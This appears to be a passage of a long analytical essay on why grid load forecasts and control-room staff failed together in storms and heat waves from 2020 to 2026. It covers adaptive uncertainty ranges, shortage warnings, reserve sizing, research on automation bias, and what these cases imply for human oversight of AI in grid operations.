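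| Day (invented example) | Rate used | Range | Actual error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, mild | 10.0% | ±1,800 MW | 900 MW | Covered |
| 2, severe cold | 10.3% | ±1,750 MW | 4,500 MW | Missed |
| 3, severe cold | 7.6% | ±2,000 MW | 4,500 MW | Missed |
| 4, mild | 4.9% | ±2,400 MW | 700 MW | Covered |
| 5, mild | 5.2% | ±2,350 MW | 800 MW | Covered |

The range was narrowest on the first day of severe cold, because the previous forecast had been right, and widest on the mild day after the cold had passed. In practice the range would adjust even more slowly, because an operator makes its day-ahead forecast before it knows the current day's peak.

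Gibbs and Candès used a much smaller γ of 0.005 to keep the ranges stable. After two misses, the rate would fall only from 10% to 9.1%. After 23 misses in a row, the rate would fall below zero and the range would become infinite. Until then, the range can't be wider than the largest past error in its sample, though operators could add each new error to the sample.

The method guarantees only its long-run average miss rate. With a 10% target and γ = 0.005, the actual miss rate over T forecasts must be within 181 ÷ T of the target. For 365 daily forecasts, this allows a gap of almost 50 percentage points. Guaranteeing a gap of at most one point takes 18,100 forecasts, or about 50 years of daily forecasting. These are worst-case limits, and the method did much better on stock-market data, but the guarantee doesn't cover any particular storm.

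Recent errors are more useful when a change lasts. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (Yao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of the power use of a 448-GPU computing cluster whose workload had risen partway through the training period. One model's 90% ranges for the next 24 hours covered only 63.4% of outcomes. Correcting them with errors from the previous two weeks, sorted by how busy the cluster was, raised coverage to 87.3%. A second model, which took the last 24 hours of data as input, reached 87.6% without correction, and the correction mainly widened its ranges.

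*Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) describes similar gains for prices, including one method that raised coverage to 90% from between 52% and 72%. Misses can still cluster. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) compared six methods on about six weeks of half-hourly electricity demand in New South Wales. Their coverage was between 92.7% and 95%, but the longest run of misses varied from one to seven half-hours. DtACI, a later version of adaptive conformal inference, missed six in a row, and at least one of its ranges had no limits, which made its average width infinite. An unlimited range can warn staff that the forecast is uncertain, but it does not help them decide how many plants to run.

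### How many warnings would be false?

Serious misses are rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose load exceeds an operator's forecast by more than 5% on two days a year. The table shows three possible warning thresholds, with invented but fairly generous detection rates.

| Ordinary days flagged | Serious misses caught | Warnings a year | Warnings before a serious miss | Share that are right |
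|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 4.6 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 5% | 80% | 19.8 | 1.6 | 8% |
| 10% | 90% | 38.1 | 1.8 | 5% |

At the middle threshold, staff would get a warning about every 18 days, and roughly one in twelve would come before a serious miss. For a disaster that happens once in ten years, the same threshold would give about 230 warnings for each correct one. Adding detectors increases false alarms. If staff ran four independent detectors, each flagging 5% of ordinary days, at least one would go off on about 68 days a year.

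As a rule of thumb, even an 8% chance justifies a precaution that costs less than 8% of the harm it would prevent. Calling in extra staff or asking plants to confirm their fuel supply might meet that test, but committing thousands of megawatts on every warning would soon become very expensive.

Australia has run such a system for years. Its rules, set out in *Declaration of Lack of Reserve Conditions* by the market rule-maker, AEMC, require a notice when the chance of involuntary load shedding is "more than remote". The grid operator, AEMO, issues the lower two levels of notice when reserves fall below the higher of the largest single loss the grid might plausibly suffer and a "forecast uncertainty measure".

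The uncertainty measure comes from a machine-learning model that estimates, with 95% confidence, how large the forecast error could be. According to AEMO's *Changes to Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2024), the model uses data going back to 2012. Its inputs include the forecast temperature, the time, the mix of power plants running and the current error in the demand forecast. Because the model uses the current error, the measure can rise once a forecast has started to go wrong, much like the adaptive method.

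Shell Energy and two industry groups complained that the 95% level caused too many false alarms and asked for 50%. AEMO postponed the question to a later review. The complaint is reasonable, but if forecasts are too high as often as they are too low, the median error is about zero, so a 50% level would allow almost nothing for uncertainty.

In the year to June 2025, AEMO issued an average of 60 forecast notices and 15 actual ones each quarter, according to AEMC's *The National Electricity Market Reliability & Security Report FY2025* (2026). None was at level 3, the highest. Some of the roughly 45 forecast shortages that did not occur each quarter may have been prevented, because AEMO uses the notices to ask companies to supply more power. Afterwards, these cannot be distinguished from false alarms. The uncertainty measure set the threshold for 22% of notices, down from 32% the year before,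 even though average load forecast errors had grown in every region. AEMC suggests that AEMO's new model may partly explain the drop.

### Using uncertainty to set reserves

A grid operator can also automatically hold more reserve when uncertainty rises, so that staff do not have to judge each warning. MISO goes furthest with this approach. *Dynamic reserve* (2026) describes how MISO uses machine-learning models to forecast the combined uncertainty from load, wind, solar, plant failures, trade with neighbours and transmission limits, and adjusts its reserve requirements to match.

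Others use simpler methods based on past errors. S&P Global reported that in July 2025 FERC approved New York's plan for an extra "uncertainty reserve", sized by a formula from past forecast errors. PJM's *Real-Time Net-Load Uncertainty Quantification* describes a method that takes the 95th percentile of past changes in its load, wind and solar forecasts. CAISO has worked with researchers on sizing reserves, as described in *Operating Dynamic Reserve Dimensioning Using Probabilistic Forecasts*. In Europe, N-SIDE's *Dynamic reserve dimensioning*, a sales page for forecasting software, displays the logos of Elia, TenneT, Energinet and AST, but this is only weak evidence of how those operators set reserves.

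The results so far are modest. AEMO activated its emergency reserves once in the year to June 2025, after forecasting a shortage that then occurred. Those reserves cost about A$24 million for the year. MISO shed no load in the storms of early 2026, but it needed emergency power from PJM. Neither outcome shows what would have happened with a fixed reserve.

Yao and colleagues sized a reserve to cover the worst hour of the next day, aiming to fall short 10% of the time. When they simulated each hour's error separately, the reserve was 9.43 kW and fell short 3.3% of the time. Real errors tend to persist from one hour to the next, so there are fewer independent chances of a very bad hour. When they simulated that persistence, the reserve dropped to 7.59 kW, it fell short 7.6% of the time, and the total cost was 10.6% lower.

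This saves money on ordinary days, but a reserve based on a percentile of past errors is still a poor guide to a record storm, because the percentile doesn't depend on how large the errors above it were. If an operator set the reserve at the 95th percentile of 1,000 past errors, it would be the same size even if the worst 50 errors had been twice as large.

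## Why operators and models failed at the same time

Grid operators have staff check a model's forecast partly because people can consider things missing from its data. In these crises, staff nearly always knew beforehand that trouble was likely. FERC and NERC report that TVA recognised on 14 December 2022, nine days before its first power cuts, that severe Arctic cold was likely over Christmas. But staff misjudged how far load would rise, how many plants would fail, or whether an emergency tool would work. On these points they often had no better evidence than the model.

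Before the Texas blackouts of February 2021, ERCOT knew early in the month that cold weather was coming and told plant owners on the 8th to prepare, according to FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021). Ava Community Energy's *Impact of ERCOT February Extreme Weather Event* (2021) gives a demand forecast of 75,000 MW, but load never reached that level because ERCOT was cutting customers off. Reuters' *Demand at largest US electric grid hovers near winter record* (2026) reports that by Thursday, January 29, 2026, PJM had lowered its forecast for Friday's peak from 148,000 MW to about 142,000 MW.

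| Case | What left its usual range | Warning beforehand | What the model or tool did | What staff did | When they noticed | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, August 2020 | Heat across the West, with much more solar power than in earlier heat waves | Summer assessment; alert a day ahead | Load forecast within 2%, but market software accepted too many exports | Asked for help and conservation | Shortage: a day ahead. Software fault: after the outages | Imports and short rotating outages |
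| New Zealand, August 2021 | Record load with little spare supply | Notices from 6:42 a.m. | Load forecast within 0.3%, but the emergency tool set wrong limits | Sent out the limits without checking them against current load | Within 29 minutes, from companies' calls | Switching off water heaters |
| PJM, December 2022 | Sudden severe cold at Christmas | Staff email four days ahead | Forecasts 5–8% too low | Raised one day's forecast too little and lowered the next day's | Afternoon of 23 December | Export cuts, demand response and emergency generation |
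| TVA, December 2022 | The same cold, and plant failures | Nine days ahead | Forecast about 7% too low | Relied on neighbours for extra power | Early on 23 December | Emergency imports, then load shedding |
| Texas, December 2022 | An early cold front, soon after a software upgrade | Forecasts that looked obviously too low | Main model subtracted the holiday twice; backup also too low | Switched to the backup and to cautious wind and solar forecasts | Software fault: before the affected days | Plenty of spare generation |
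| PJM, January 2026 | Storm closures, and cold milder than forecast | Closures announced overnight | Forecast up to 7.7% too high | Started plants early | A day ahead for 30 January | Spare capacity, at a high cost |

### Four ways the check failed

In some cases, staff relied on the same history as the model. PJM's forecasters used their own judgment to correct the models' holiday forecasts, but they calculated the correction from the models' errors at earlier Christmases, which were all milder. Similarly, California's planners kept a 15% margin that recent summers had given them little reason to question.

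Staff also explained early signs away. When PJM's load ran low on the morning of 23 December, forecasters put it down to the holiday, though the cold had not yet reached the eastern part of the grid. Suppose they had started out 60% sure of a strong holiday effect and 40% sure that the cold was simply late. If a low morning load had an 80% chance under the first explanation and 70% under the second, seeing it should have raised their confidence in the holiday effect only to 63%:

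(0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.63

The observation fitted the alternative nearly as well as it fitted their explanation. Even at 5:45 p.m. that day, PJM's forecast for 6 p.m. was 4.25% too low, according to Sotkiewicz's figures. Some New Zealand companies made a different version of this mistake when they discounted a serious warning because milder ones had come to nothing.

At other times, staff saw the danger but lacked the data to estimate its size. SPP had no good record of how extreme wind chill affects load, and MISO had no comparable December day. More practice with emergency procedures would not have filled these gaps. PJM held an emergency drill on 3 November 2022 and rehearsed its cold-weather advisory on 16 December, a week before the storm. Its staff knew which steps to take in a shortage, but they could not learn from the drills how wrong the load forecast might be.

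Finally, some staff saw the danger but had a faulty tool. New Zealand's emergency limits and California's export check both failed this way, as did the forecasting software in Texas in December 2022. On 24 December 2022, Duke Energy's automated tool for rotating outages also failed, so its staff had to restore power by hand. Duke had told customers to expect outages of 30 to 60 minutes, but they lasted hours. FERC and NERC take this account from a report by South Carolina's Office of Regulatory Staff, and Duke disputed several of that report's findings.

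### How much a human check adds

Suppose a model's forecast fails badly on 5% of days and the staff's judgment fails on 10%. If the two were independent, both would fail on only 0.5% of days. But if the same conditions mislead both, joint failures are more common. For failure rates p and q with correlation r,

P(both fail) = pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Each failure is a yes-or-no outcome, with standard deviation √(p(1 − p)) for the model and √(q(1 − q)) for the staff. Multiplying the two standard deviations by the correlation r gives the covariance, which is how much the probability of joint failure exceeds pq. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.10, the product of the standard deviations is about 0.065, which gives the following results.

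| Correlation r | Days when both fail | Model failures that staff catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 2.1% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5.0% | 0% |

If the correlation between staff and model failures is 0.5, the staff are right on 90% of all days but miss three-quarters of the model's failures. Halving the staff's failure rate to 5% alone reduces joint failures from 3.8% to 2.6% of days, whereas halving only the correlation reduces them to 2.1%. An operator might therefore gain more from a reviewer with different evidence than from a more accurate one with the same evidence.

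Failures can be this highly correlated even if staff don't copy the model. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 days are extreme. The model fails on 45 of those and on 5 of the 950 ordinary days, while staff fail on 40 extreme and 60 ordinary days. The overall failure rates are again 5% for the model and 10% for staff. Even if the failures are independent within each kind of day, both fail on about 36 days, or 3.6%, nearly all of them extreme. Staff would catch about 94% of the model's failures on ordinary days but only 20% on extreme days. A grid operator that judged its staff by a mild year would greatly overestimate how many of the model's failures they would catch in extreme weather.

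The grid inquiries cover too few events to estimate r for any control room. The formula also treats failure as all or nothing, but PJM's staff, for example, were partly right about 23 December.

### Research on people and automation

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people with the rest, including rare emergencies. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic system may perform like a beginner when it fails. Operators also need time to understand a system's current state before they can control it well. In plants run by hand, they sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this.

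Bainbridge also doubted that people could act as monitors. She cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Checking a computer's decisions is harder still, because the computer may weigh too many factors too quickly for a person to follow. Training cannot fully solve the problem, because a simulator cannot reproduce a fault nobody knows about. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

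Her paper is an argument based on studies of industrial plants and cockpits, not a test of forecasting. It fits New Zealand's emergency tool well, since staff had only used it for small local shortages, but it fits PJM's forecasters less well. They reviewed and adjusted the load forecast every day, so their skills had not faded. However, their practice on mild holidays had made them confident in a correction that was wrong for a cold holiday.

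Automation bias is people's tendency to accept what an automated aid indicates without looking further. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid that was usually right and some without one. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid wrongly recommended an action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their other instruments were correct.

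Automation bias explains little of what happened in these grid crises. PJM's staff overrode their models, and ERCOT's staff rejected a forecast that looked wrong. WEL Networks in New Zealand followed a faulty limit, but only after questioning it and being told to comply, so it seems to have been obeying the grid operator more than trusting a computer.

These cases raise the harder problem of when people should overrule a formula. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known answer in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. A sensible person would drop the formula, because the broken leg is easy to verify, too rare for the formula to include, and nearly certain to keep him at home. Meehl also warned that people who look for such exceptions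 tend to find too many.

In a broken-leg case, people know something that makes the new prediction obvious. The doubled holiday reduction in Texas fit this description well, since staff could see that the model was subtracting too much. PJM's low morning load was a poor fit because it had two plausible causes. The cold itself fell in between. Staff could be confident that it would raise load, but they had to estimate by how much, which neither they nor the model had done before.

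Companies that forecast sales face this choice every month, and they provide far more data than grid emergencies do. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies whose planners adjusted a computer's output. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy at three of the four companies. Large adjustments helped most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests that planners were too optimistic about sales. Franses and Legerstee (2010) found less benefit at a pharmaceutical company, where experts' adjusted forecasts were at best about as accurate as the model's.

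PJM made two adjustments for the 2022 storm, each about 2% of the forecast. The upward one helped and the downward one did harm, the opposite of the usual result in sales forecasting. Two cases are too few to prove anything, but the difference may reflect different biases. Sales planners may adjust upward because they hope for high demand, while PJM's forecasters were used to adjusting downward after years of correcting forecasts that were too high at Christmas. The sales finding about the size of adjustments probably applies better to grid forecasting, since planners tend to make large changes only when they have strong information.

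### Recent experiments with AI advice

Researchers now ask whether people rely on AI appropriately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

In a preregistered experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) varied how an interface presented AI advice. When participants overrode the advice, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Richer interfaces changed how often people followed the AI but did not help them tell good advice from bad. The differences between interfaces were detectable when the AI was right (p = 0.0008) but not when it was wrong (p = 0.218).

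The participants' judgment could still have been useful. Suppose an AI model is right 80% of the time, and a person overrides 40% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. The person is twice as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one, but right answers are four times as common, so in 100 cases the person overrides 8 wrong answers and 16 right ones. If the model's accuracy falls to 50%, the same person overrides 20 wrong answers and 10 right ones. Human checking could thus become more valuable in unfamiliar conditions if people can still recognise errors there, but the grid cases give reason to doubt that they can.

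*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested whether an AI assistant can help by adapting to how much its user trusts it. Participants answered 30 science questions or made 30 medical diagnoses in a row. For the science questions, some had a well-calibrated assistant that was right 71% of the time, and others had an overconfident one that was right 64% of the time. When the assistant gave supporting explanations at low trust and counterarguments at high trust, inappropriate reliance fell by up to 38%. Such help depends on the assistant having a good counterargument, which would be hard to find in conditions missing from its data.

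Gaps in training data can also change how people use a model. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), 46 participants worked with one AI model trained on balanced data and another trained on data in which some categories were rare. With the unbalanced model, people relied mainly on their own judgment. With the balanced one, 20 combined their own judgment with the AI's, 11 relied mostly on the AI, and 7 relied mostly on themselves. So people can become warier of a model trained on thin data, but they can't tell from general wariness which forecast to reject or how much to change it.

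Unlike these three experiments, the earlier study *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations on Human-AI Decision Making* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) deliberately took an AI model outside its training range. It compared people working with AI on familiar and unfamiliar cases. The AI alone generally did better than people working with it, but its advantage was smaller on unfamiliar cases, which is mildly encouraging for human checks. However, the participants were judging individual cases, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending, and were not responding to a record-breaking event.

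### Did frozen plants and missing fuel matter more?

One objection is that better forecasts do not keep power plants running, and the official findings largely support it. Mechanical and electrical faults caused 41% of the outages in December 2022, freezing 31%, and problems with gas fuel 20%, according to a summary of the federal inquiry by WPLN, a Nashville radio station. The Kentucky Public Service Commission, citing the federal inquiry and LG&E/KU's own report, lists lost generation and withdrawn imports as the causes of the Kentucky blackouts, and does not list the load forecast. South Carolina's regulatory staff gave forecasting more weight. They listed five causes of Duke's outages, the first being that Duke had badly underestimated demand and failed to update its forecasts.

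Texas in February 2021 is the clearest case for the objection. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021) reports that an average of 34,000 MW of generation was out for more than two days. Nobody can know exactly how high load would have risen without the power cuts, but even if the 75,000 MW forecast had been 5% too low, the error would have been 3,750 MW, about a ninth of the outages.

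The objection doesn't show that models and staff were reliable together, because operators also had to forecast plant failures. They based those forecasts on past winters and on information from plant owners, and both were misleading. FERC and NERC found that over 75% of the units that had outages from freezing in the 2022 storm failed at temperatures above their documented minimum. PJM's seasonal study had allowed for 16,500 MW of outages, the loss of its largest single source and no wind or solar power. It still showed 9,318 MW to spare at a 90/10 peak of 143,782 MW, well above the actual load. The study failed because PJM lost about 47,000 MW, far more than the study had allowed for.

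### What a perfect load forecast would have changed

The inquiries allow a rough estimate of what would have happened if every operator had known the exact load and nothing else had changed.

| Event | Load forecast error | Supply lost | Likely effect of a perfect load forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 14 August 2020 | 825 MW | About 2,100 MW of breakdowns | Small, since the software fault would still have let exports through |
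| New Zealand, 9 August 2021 | About 20 MW at most | About 390 MW of hydro and wind | None |
| TVA, 23 December 2022 | 2,262 MW | 6,705 MW | Might have reduced or prevented the first cut |
| PJM, 24 December 2022 | 9,390 MW | About 47,000 MW | Perhaps 3,600 MW more supply for PJM and its neighbours |

The PJM estimate starts with the 3,000 MW of slow-starting plants and adds the 1,692 MW that was in maintenance but could have been available with a correct forecast three days ahead. If 24% of this total had failed, as in the rest of the fleet, about 3,600 MW would have remained.

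PJM did not shed load, so most of the benefit of a better forecast would have gone to its neighbours. According to PJM's review, it cut exports by well over 3,000 MW during the evening peak on 23 December. Kentucky's LG&E/KU cut off about 300 MW of load that evening after losing 400 MW of imports, so a better forecast in PJM might have prevented that blackout. But PJM was nearly 3,000 MW short at one point and would have needed much of the extra supply itself. In the worst hour of the next morning, it cut exports by more than 9,000 MW, far more than the additional plants could have covered.

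Earlier orders to gas plants might have helped more. According to FERC and NERC, gas plants with a combined 9,913 MW were out on 24 December because of market problems, such as being unable to find a gas seller. Some could probably have bought gas if operators had anticipated the actual load and called on them sooner. That figure is an upper limit on what earlier orders could have recovered, because gas production had fallen sharply and a plant that bought early might only have left another without fuel.

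The load error was a substantial part of the surprise for TVA. Its winter plan allowed for 2,800 MW of unplanned outages, and on the first morning it lost 3,905 MW more than that. The load error was 2,262 MW, about 37% of the total when added to those excess outages. The same calculation for PJM on 24 December gives 26%, based on about 27,000 MW of outages beyond a 10% failure rate.

A grid sheds load only when the total shortage passes a limit, so these shares do not show how much each error contributed to the power cuts. TVA's first cut was about 1,700 MW, less than either its load error or its excess outages. Removing either one might have prevented the cut, though a better forecast would have helped only if TVA could have used it to get more supply. The next day's events suggest this would have been difficult, because TVA had a more realistic forecast and still had to make a larger cut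 when its imports failed. Santee Cooper, one of the two operators with the lowest forecast errors that day, also shed load.

A perfect day-ahead forecast would probably have prevented some of the smaller cuts in December 2022, but not most of the 5,400 MW that operators shed. An accurate forecast months ahead could have helped more. According to Ava Community Energy, demand in Texas in February 2021 was about 30% above the expected winter peak. By the time the day-ahead forecast showed this, it was too late to protect the plants against freezing.

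## What the grid inquiries imply for overseeing AI

Grid operators already use machine learning to make forecasts and size some reserves. In North America, NERC-certified staff still make control-room decisions, and AI mostly supplies them with information. The US government and some companies now want to give it a larger role. The crises since 2020 suggest ways to supervise it, though some suit forecasting models better than AI systems that act on their own.

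### AI in control rooms today

ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools that the Texas grid operator built itself. One predicts how much energy the state's batteries will hold, and the other predicts the load of large customers that can cut their use at short notice. Every day ERCOT refits the models to the previous 240 hours of data. This keeps them current as new batteries and customers connect, but after ten mild days the data include no cold weather. Most of the models ERCOT averages are built from decision trees, which can hardly predict values outside the range of their data. ERCOT runs an additional neural network for some extreme weather.

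| Use of AI | Status | Role in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT's battery and flexible-load forecasts | In use | Staff consult them |
| ERCOT's search for errors in market prices | In development in 2025 | Would flag errors that staff now miss, some for over six months |
| MISO's forecast of combined uncertainty | In use | Helps set the reserve requirement |
| AEMO's forecast uncertainty measure | In use | Can set the threshold for a shortage notice |
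| Language models that recommend load shedding | A possibility ERCOT has raised | Would advise staff |

MISO's and AEMO's models come closest to automating decisions, because their output can change a requirement or a threshold without anyone judging the individual case. ERCOT says AI has been adopted slowly partly because its results are hard to explain.

Interest in using AI to run the grid is still growing. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to support grid operators in real time. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists a partnership with Google on AI-driven forecasting at Santee Cooper, one of the utilities that shed load in December 2022, and a New York audit that listed utilities' "growing dependency" on AI as a risk.

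Kroposki (2025), in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a presentation from a US national laboratory, introduces the subject with the Texas storm of February 2021. Load reached about 69,000 MW, compared with 67,000 MW for an extreme winter peak. Kroposki adds that even regular weather can set off many alarms. AI could plausibly help staff sort these alarms, but the storm is a harder case for any model fitted to past events.

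*Artificial Intelligence* (Dziho, 2026), a presentation from NERC's regional body for Texas, calls AI a moderate risk to reliability and a tool that does not replace engineers or operators. In its outline of real-time use, a model makes a prediction and an operator reviews it before anyone acts.

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies in seven countries, including CISA in the US and ASD's ACSC in Australia, released more detailed advice on using AI in systems that run physical equipment. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (NSA, 2025) advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and says that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions. The advice is not binding, and it fits load forecasts poorly because a forecast doesn't control equipment directly. A forecast can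 still have much the same effect as a command, as when PJM's low forecast in December 2022 kept slow-starting plants switched off.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act places legal duties on the developers and users of high-risk AI systems, which under Annex III include AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that not every AI system in a listed sector counts as high-risk. The preamble to the 2024 Act describes a safety component as one that directly protects infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. On that reading, a tool that detects dangerous overloads would probably qualify, but an ordinary load forecast probably would not, even though a bad forecast can contribute to blackouts.

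The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current rules on human oversight. Developers must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override it
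- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that, amendments came into force that moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. AI built into products already covered by EU safety law has until 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendments also clarified the scope of the grace period for systems already on the market. Under the 2024 text, most of those systems face the duties only if their design later changes significantly, so an operator could keep using an older system for years without Article 14 applying.

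PJM's forecasters could already do most of what Article 14 requires. On 23 December 2022 they overrode the models and made the next day's forecast worse. Article 14 gives people the power to intervene, but it cannot ensure that they have good evidence when they do. *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes the related criticism that the Act, by focusing on developers, neglects how a system's design and the setting where it is used cause automation bias. The Act does separately require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

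### Giving overseers information the model lacks

People are most useful for checking a model's output when they have evidence the model did not use, because otherwise both tend to fail on the same days. At PJM, that evidence could have been the load in the western zones, and in New Zealand, each company's current load. CISA and ASD's ACSC give similar advice for industrial sites, where staff can learn to check AI output against separate sensors.

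It is hard to keep the overseers' evidence separate from the model's. An operator has good reason to feed every useful source into the model, but each addition takes away some of the overseers' independence. The operator could hold one source back, such as a second weather vendor, and accept slightly worse forecasts on ordinary days, but that is hard to justify if the source clearly improves the model. It may be easier to give overseers information that models handle badly, such as information from phone calls to plant owners or late announcements of school closures.

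Overseers may also give too much weight to information that only they have, as Meehl's warning about exceptions suggests. Showing them how their past overrides turned out would help, though few of those overrides will have been made in extreme weather.

### Limits and fallbacks agreed in advance

Once an emergency has begun, staff are busy and may already have settled on an explanation, so it is a bad time to decide whether to trust a model. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, for example when performance falls too low. In a fast-moving storm, a performance threshold is triggered too late, but a rule based on forecast conditions could take effect days earlier. An operator might decide in October that whenever the predicted temperature is lower than any in the model's data, staff will plan for the highest of several demand forecasts and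 start slow plants early.

If such a rule applied on four days a year and cost $5 million each time, it would pay for itself by preventing a $300 million loss at least once every 15 years. The cost could be much larger, as PJM's payments to power plants in early 2026 showed.

Fixed limits are crude, and a limit based on temperature alone could miss a cold Christmas. Dropping a model helps only if its replacement is better, and ERCOT's backup forecasts in December 2022 were also too low.

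Operators can easily test a fallback by running it in the background every day and scoring it beside the main model. They can also compare the two on extreme days they left out when fitting both. Neither test shows whether staff can make the switch under pressure, so operators would also need to use the fallback for real occasionally. If the fallback is one percentage point less accurate on a 100,000 MW grid, using it one day a month would add about 1,000 MW of error on 12 days a year. Staff would naturally choose days with plenty of spare capacity, but success in easy conditions can mislead, as it did with Transpower's emergency tool.

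Sometimes the fallback is a person doing the job by hand. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to do this, so keeping a manual fallback requires regular practice.

### Drills for events that have never happened

PJM rehearsed its cold-weather procedures a week before the 2022 storm and still misjudged the load. A more useful drill would include a bad forecast. The organisers could give staff a plausible forecast, then have load run 10% above it while a quarter of the power plants fail and neighbouring grids stop exporting power. They would not tell staff which figures on the screens were wrong, so staff would practise noticing a bad forecast as well as responding to a shortage.

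No operator can rehearse every combination of hazards. Ten hazards, such as a public holiday, a gas shortage or a failed data feed, make 45 pairs, which would take more than 11 years to cover at one drill a quarter. Organisers will be inclined to choose drills that resemble the last disaster, which could prepare staff for the wrong problem. Staff who had spent three years practising for forecasts that were too low would have been badly prepared for January 2026, when PJM's forecasts were too high.

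Drills also take people away from the control room, which Transpower found difficult even for ordinary training.

### Scoring models by their worst misses

Two of Dziho's teaching examples show how reassuring an average can be. In the first, simple models predicted hourly load in Texas with a typical error of 1 to 1.3%, because load usually resembles recent load. Dziho points out that they had no data on weather or holidays. In the second, a model that labelled points on a small network as normal or at risk of voltage problems was right 84% of the time but missed 5 of the 21 points at risk.

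ERCOT reports the accuracy of its battery and flexible-load tools for a typical week. A grid operator choosing a forecasting system would learn more from the system's ten largest errors, including whether each forecast was too high or too low and the conditions at the time. The operator could also ask for the system's errors on extreme days that the developer had excluded from the training data.

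The weakness of this measure is that large misses are rare, so luck has a big influence on the record. If a model has a serious miss once every five years on average, and the misses occur independently, the chance of none in three years is

e^(−3/5) ≈ 0.55

so a clean record over three years says little. Scoring only the worst underestimates would also reward forecasts that are always too high, so operators still need the average error, and the average bias, alongside the worst cases.

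### Recording who changed what, and why

Outsiders can only infer that PJM's staff set the evening forecast for 23 December 2022 by hand and left it unchanged all morning. A log entry with a name, a time, the old and new values and a reason would settle the question. After a few years, researchers could also use such entries to learn which kinds of adjustment improve forecasts, as they have done for sales forecasts.

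Control rooms already keep records of operators' actions. AESO's *TOP-001-AB-6*, an Alberta reliability standard that takes effect in 2028, accepts dated logs and time-stamped voice recordings as evidence. Records of AI seem to be worse. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), an expert said most utilities "could not reconstruct" what an AI system had read and done, or why. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging AI decisions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines.

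Writing down reasons distracts staff from the grid when it most needs their attention, so voice recordings or a short list of codes may work better than prose. Staff may also write defensively if they expect lawyers to read the log. No-blame discussions, like those PJM held after the 2022 storm, may help. An AI system can easily write out reasons, but they may not be what produced its output, so its log should also include its inputs and actions.

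### Why a stop button is not enough

Unlike a machine tool, which can stand still, a grid has no obvious safe state, because customers keep drawing power while the software is off. If staff stop a load forecast, they need another one within hours, and if they stop software that adjusts generator output, something else has to take over within minutes or seconds.

On the evening of 14 August 2020, California's wind and solar output fell by about 5,400 MW in 115 minutes, or 47 MW a minute. If AI had been directing other plants to fill the gap, and staff had stopped it and needed 20 minutes to understand the situation and take over, supply could have fallen behind demand by as much as 940 MW. That is nearly the 1,000 MW of demand that CAISO cut that evening.

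Stopping the software also doesn't undo its earlier decisions. The exports that California's market software accepted a day ahead had become firm commitments by the time supply ran short. Operators also can't recover the hours when a slow plant should have been starting up. Holding the software's last output steady is no safer if conditions are changing, as PJM's unchanging forecast showed.

CISA and ASD's ACSC want AI systems to fail without disrupting critical operations, and want emergency procedures to cover how to bypass or replace them. A grid operator would therefore need a replacement that already has current data, and someone assigned to review what the AI has committed the grid to. Staff could also have a way to stop the AI from issuing instructions while still receiving its advice. These measures are far more expensive than a stop button, and the replacement may share the main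 system's faults if it depends on the same data.

### How AI agents differ from load forecasts

Unlike a load forecast, which has no goals, an AI agent takes a series of actions to carry out a task. Its errors may also surface months later, whereas a forecast's error is clear within hours, once the actual load is known.

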